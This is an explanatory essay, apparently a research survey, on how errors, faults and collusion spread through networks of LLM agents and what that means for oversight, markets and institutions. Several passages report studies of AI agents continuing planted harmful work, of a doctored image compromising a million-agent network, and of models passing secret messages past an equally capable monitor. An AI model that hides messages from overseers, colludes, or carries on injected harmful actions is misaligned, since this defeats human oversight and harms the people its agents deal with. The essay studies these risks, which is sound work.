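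*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) points out that checks on incoming work can catch mistakes an agent inherits but not those it then makes. Even if every agent repaired every error in the work it received, a chain of ten agents that are each 90% reliable would still fail 10% of the time, because no agent checks the last one's work.

The chain model's main weakness is that it treats mistakes as independent. *Maat* (2026) describes how an invented discount becomes an incorrect invoice because later agents treat earlier results as fact. The model already counts any mistake as a failure, so this makes failed chains more harmful, not more common. *GraphFlow* (2026), which covers automated work in clinics, notes that the formula can be wrong in either direction. One outage can stop several steps at once, while a retry or a person can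 rescue a failed step.

### Why agents make the same mistakes

If all ten agents failed on exactly the same jobs, the chain would succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%. Shared mistakes therefore help an unchecked chain, but they make checking less effective, because a checker that makes the same mistake as an agent approves the faulty work. If a checker shares half of the agents' mistakes and misses all of those, but catches 80% of the rest, it catches 40% overall. The chain in the third row of the table then succeeds 48% of the time, instead of the 66% it reaches when the checker catches 80% of all mistakes.

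AI models share many mistakes, probably because companies train them on similar data in similar ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, while random wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement could come from faulty answer keys, which would mark two good models wrong for giving the same right answer.

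Asking several models the same question doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters.

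Checks that don't rely on a model's judgment, such as running the code or recalculating the spreadsheet, avoid much of this problem. Using a different model to check the work may also help. When Dastidar replaced a small, specially trained checker with the model that had done the work, the number of rescued spreadsheets fell from six to two. Those numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the idea that models judge their own work poorly.

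If models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, a tenfold gain would leave fewer mistakes to catch, but a second model would catch a smaller share of them.

### How errors and instructions spread

An agent that accepts a false claim or a malicious instruction may pass it on. The spread depends on

spread factor = contacts per agent × chance of passing it on to each contact

If each affected agent has 20 contacts and a 10% chance of affecting each one, it affects two more on average, a factor of 2, and the tenth round adds about a thousand cases. If the chance falls tenfold to 1%, the factor is 0.2, and one case leads to an average of 0.25 more in total before the spread dies out. But if each agent then has 200 contacts instead of 20, the factor is 2 again.

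Agents could plausibly have more contacts, because the world's computers can run several times as many agents each year. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that more contacts don't always mean more spread. If an agent sends a fixed number of messages before somebody corrects it, extra contacts only divide the same messages among more recipients. An agent with 200 contacts that has time to message only 20 of them still has a factor of 0.2. Ten times as many contacts would raise the factor to 2 only if agents also sent ten times as many messages.

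The average can also hide the effects of network structure and chance. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors quickly filled networks with many links or a central hub, and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. In simulations with 32 agents, Niu and colleagues found that a factor of 1.2 led to a large outbreak in about 20% of runs, and a factor of 0.64 in about 5%.

Cutting contacts can make agents less accurate, because they also use contacts to compare answers. In an example from Niu and colleagues, agents that are right 65% of the time alone need 16 contacts each before a majority vote is right 90% of the time. If agents accept a third of the false claims they receive, they can safely have 16 to 24 contacts. If they accept two-thirds, errors spread even with 16 contacts, so no network is both accurate and safe. Better agents would ease this conflict because they would reject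 more false claims and need fewer contacts to be accurate. An agent that is right 90% of the time alone needs no contacts to reach that target. The example again assumes that agents make mistakes independently, so real agents would need more contacts than it suggests.

Niu and colleagues also tested the idea on six agents running on Grok 4.3. They planted a false claim with one agent and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. The average rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five, exactly a third of the neighbours each time. The researchers had given the agents reliability scores for their own information and for the claim, and the agents followed those scores in all 420 decisions. The test therefore confirms the arithmetic but does not show how easily agents mislead one another in practice.

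A longer time horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent is less likely to pass on a fault. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between starting a fault and copying one. In the paper's tests, agents rarely took harmful actions on ordinary tasks but often continued harmful work that the researchers had inserted into the agents' records. If agents start a tenth as many faults but copy them as readily as before, there will be a tenth as many outbreaks, each as large as before. The researchers planted every fault, so the tests didn't show that one would spread by itself.

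Deliberate attacks are harder to predict, because attackers can use better models too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which one doctored image was enough to compromise a network of up to a million agents. The number of rounds this takes grows slowly with the size of the network. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles each round, it passes a million after 20 rounds.

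### Human oversight

Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The formula for n agents is n × (n − 1) / 2, so ten times as many agents have about a hundred times as many pairs. A person with 40 hours a week to review the pairs could spend 53 minutes on each of the 45, but only 29 seconds on each of the 4,950.

Counting every pair as a link exaggerates the problem, because most pairs in a large network never deal with each other. If each agent works with five others, ten agents have 25 links and a hundred have 250. The reviewer's time for each link then falls to a tenth, instead of about a hundredth.

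Longer tasks can reduce the number of reviews. Suppose agents do work that would take people 1,000 hours. Dividing it into 20-hour tasks instead of two-hour tasks cuts the number of results to review from 500 to 50. The reviewer saves time if checking a long result takes less than ten times as long as checking a short one. That is likely when a test suite or a single final figure shows whether the work is right, and unlikely when the reviewer has to read all of it.

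Each missed fault may do more damage when tasks are longer. Suppose agents do 1,000 hours of work and fail one task in ten, whether the tasks take two hours or 20, and the reviewer misses one fault in ten. With two-hour tasks, the reviewer misses five faults, and redoing those tasks takes ten hours. With 20-hour tasks, the reviewer misses half a fault on average, so the average rework is also ten hours. But if other agents have built on the faulty 20-hour task and 200 hours of work have to be redone, the average rises to 100 hours. Repeating the work can't undo some faults, such as a payment to a fraudster or a deleted database.

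Longer tasks therefore make sense when the work is quick to check and easy to undo. For other work, an owner could keep reviewing at the old intervals, and a better agent would make fewer mistakes between reviews.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving most of the reviewing to AI. Automatic overseers watch every transaction and flag suspicious ones. A second automatic system can freeze accounts while it gathers evidence, and people decide only the hardest or most important cases. If agents make 10,000 deals a day, the overseers flag 1% and the second system settles 90% of those, people have ten cases to decide. With ten times as many deals, they have 100. People would have enough time only if the automatic systems also settled a larger share. A faulty deal would also never reach a person if the overseers missed the same faults as the traders.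 Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the plan.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of agent networks into three groups. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them. In collusion, agents cooperate where they are supposed to compete, usually harming others.

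Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. They trained one GPT-3.5 model to pull over to the right for an ambulance and another to pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with two of 40 for models without this training. Agents could avoid this by agreeing on a side first, although drivers may not have time to. The expectation is reasonable but not certain, since some of the most capable models had the largest safety gaps in the experiments with agent teams.

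Greater ability helps less with conflict. Suppose a seller can supply a product for $30, can make only one offer, and knows only that the buyer is equally likely to value the product at $60 or $100. Asking for $60 always earns $30, while asking for $100 earns $70 half the time, or $35 on average. A seller who wants the most money asks for $100, so half the time they lose a deal that would have created $30 of value. A more intelligent seller would make the same choice, because the buyer would still have a reason to hide what the product is worth to them. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general progress in AI may not solve such problems.

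Capable agents could, however, make new kinds of agreement possible. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that read each other's code before they decide what to do. In theory, two agents that meet only once could then cooperate, because each could see that the other will cooperate if it does. This requires a reliable way to prove that an agent is running the code it shows. In experiments, the stronger models' better bargaining came from ordinary offers and counteroffers rather than from reading code.

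Collusion may well get worse as agents improve. Hammond and colleagues report that in German markets with two competing petrol stations, margins rose by 28% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were much simpler than today's agents, so sellers don't need advanced AI to keep prices high, but better agents may hide collusion more successfully. Hammond and colleagues also describe a test in which one model had to pass a secret message to another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. This modest difference suggests that overseers don't automatically keep up when they improve at the same rate as the agents they watch.

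### Prices, firms and crashes

Hadfield and Koh ask what happens to prices when agents do the buying. Agents make it easier to search and compare, which should help customers. But agents' mistakes can make prices a poor guide to what people want. This doesn't happen if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and as often too high as too low.

A tenfold gain in each agent's accuracy can make a market as a whole less accurate if the agents all start making the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 agents each misjudge a product's value by a typical $10. If their mistakes are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average estimate is off by about 32 cents. If new agents cut the typical mistake to $1 but all make the same one, the average is off by $1, even though each customer is better off with a new agent.

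Better agents might also change the size of companies. Economists have long argued that companies stop growing when coordinating more people costs too much. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents could remove much of this cost, and they cite a model in which many specialised firms suddenly give way to a few large ones. But agents also make it cheaper to find, compare and pay outside suppliers, which gives companies less reason to do everything themselves. The effect on company size therefore depends on which of these two costs falls faster.

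Speed creates a further danger. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading helped wipe about $1 trillion off US shares in roughly 15 minutes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a crash among AI agents could spill over into the rest of the economy. They suggest giving agents a separate currency and restricting how it can be exchanged for ordinary money. The separation can only be partial, because an agent economy with no effect on the human one would be useless. Better agents could trigger a crash faster or recognise one sooner. If many of them are copies of the same model, they may all sell at once.

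Tomašev and colleagues also worry about unequal agents, because owners who get better deals through better agents can spend the gains on even better ones. One of their remedies is to give every user the same budget of agent currency for auctions of shared resources, such as computing time. They admit that a more capable agent could still bid more cleverly with the same budget.

### The optimistic and pessimistic cases

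In *The Agent Network*, van der Schaar makes an ambitious proposal, without data, for an open network in which millions of agents find one another, form alliances and trade services on behalf of individuals, companies and governments. Shared rules would cover how agents communicate, negotiate, work together and settle disputes. Such a network could give a small shop the kind of negotiator that only large companies can now afford.

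The case for optimism is that agents make bargaining easier, check each other's work and become available to almost everyone. The claim about bargaining has the best support, because stronger pairs of agents came closer to the best possible deal in experiments. Better checking depends on independent checkers, and similar models often aren't independent. Wider access depends on the price of the best agents, since an owner gains little from a cheap agent that always faces better ones.

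The pessimistic case is that agents fail together, spread faults faster than people can react, keep prices high and enrich those who already have the most. Experiments support parts of it, especially high prices and unequal deals. There is less evidence that faults spread in large cascades, because researchers have mostly planted the faults themselves. Pessimists also tend to overlook that owners can limit their agents' contacts, or stop using the agents, after a serious failure.

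The optimistic case is stronger for work with a clear shared goal and easily checked results, because everyone benefits from fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are easier to find. The pessimistic case is stronger for dealings between owners with opposed interests, because better agents pursue those interests more effectively.

The optimistic case would gain support if, as a better model spreads, agents complete more deals and the gap shrinks between the terms that owners of the best and cheapest agents get. A gap that widens with each new model would support the pessimistic case, as would a single fault that hits many unrelated owners on the same day.

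### Whether institutions set the pace

A simple model shows why people and organisations might limit the pace, as Kapoor and colleagues expect. Suppose two companies take 20 days to agree on a supply contract. Their agents spend five days finding terms, and managers and lawyers spend 15 days approving them. If the agents become ten times faster, the whole process still takes 15.5 days.

Hadfield and Koh give reasons why approval may stay slow. Markets rely on courts, contracts and records that societies built for people and companies. An AI agent has no legal identity, so a supplier that it cheats may not know whom to sue. One solution is to register every agent to a person or company that answers for its actions. But courts are often reluctant to hold people responsible for what they could not have foreseen, and it is hard to foresee what an agent will do when its instructions are very general.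 Another solution is to treat agents somewhat like corporations, which can be sued in their own name. The agents would then need their own assets for a court to seize.

The 20-day model treats approval time as fixed, which is its weak point. Competing companies may drop approvals that slow them down, or let agents make small deals without approval. Tomašev and colleagues think that an agent economy will emerge by default, without anyone designing it. If they are right, weak institutions won't delay the growth of agent networks much but will make the networks' failures worse.

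Comparing places that have the same models but different rules could show whether institutions or the agents' abilities determine how fast trade between agents grows. If trade grows mainly where the law has settled who pays for an agent's mistakes, that would suggest institutions matter more, whereas a jump everywhere soon after a better model comes out would suggest abilities do.
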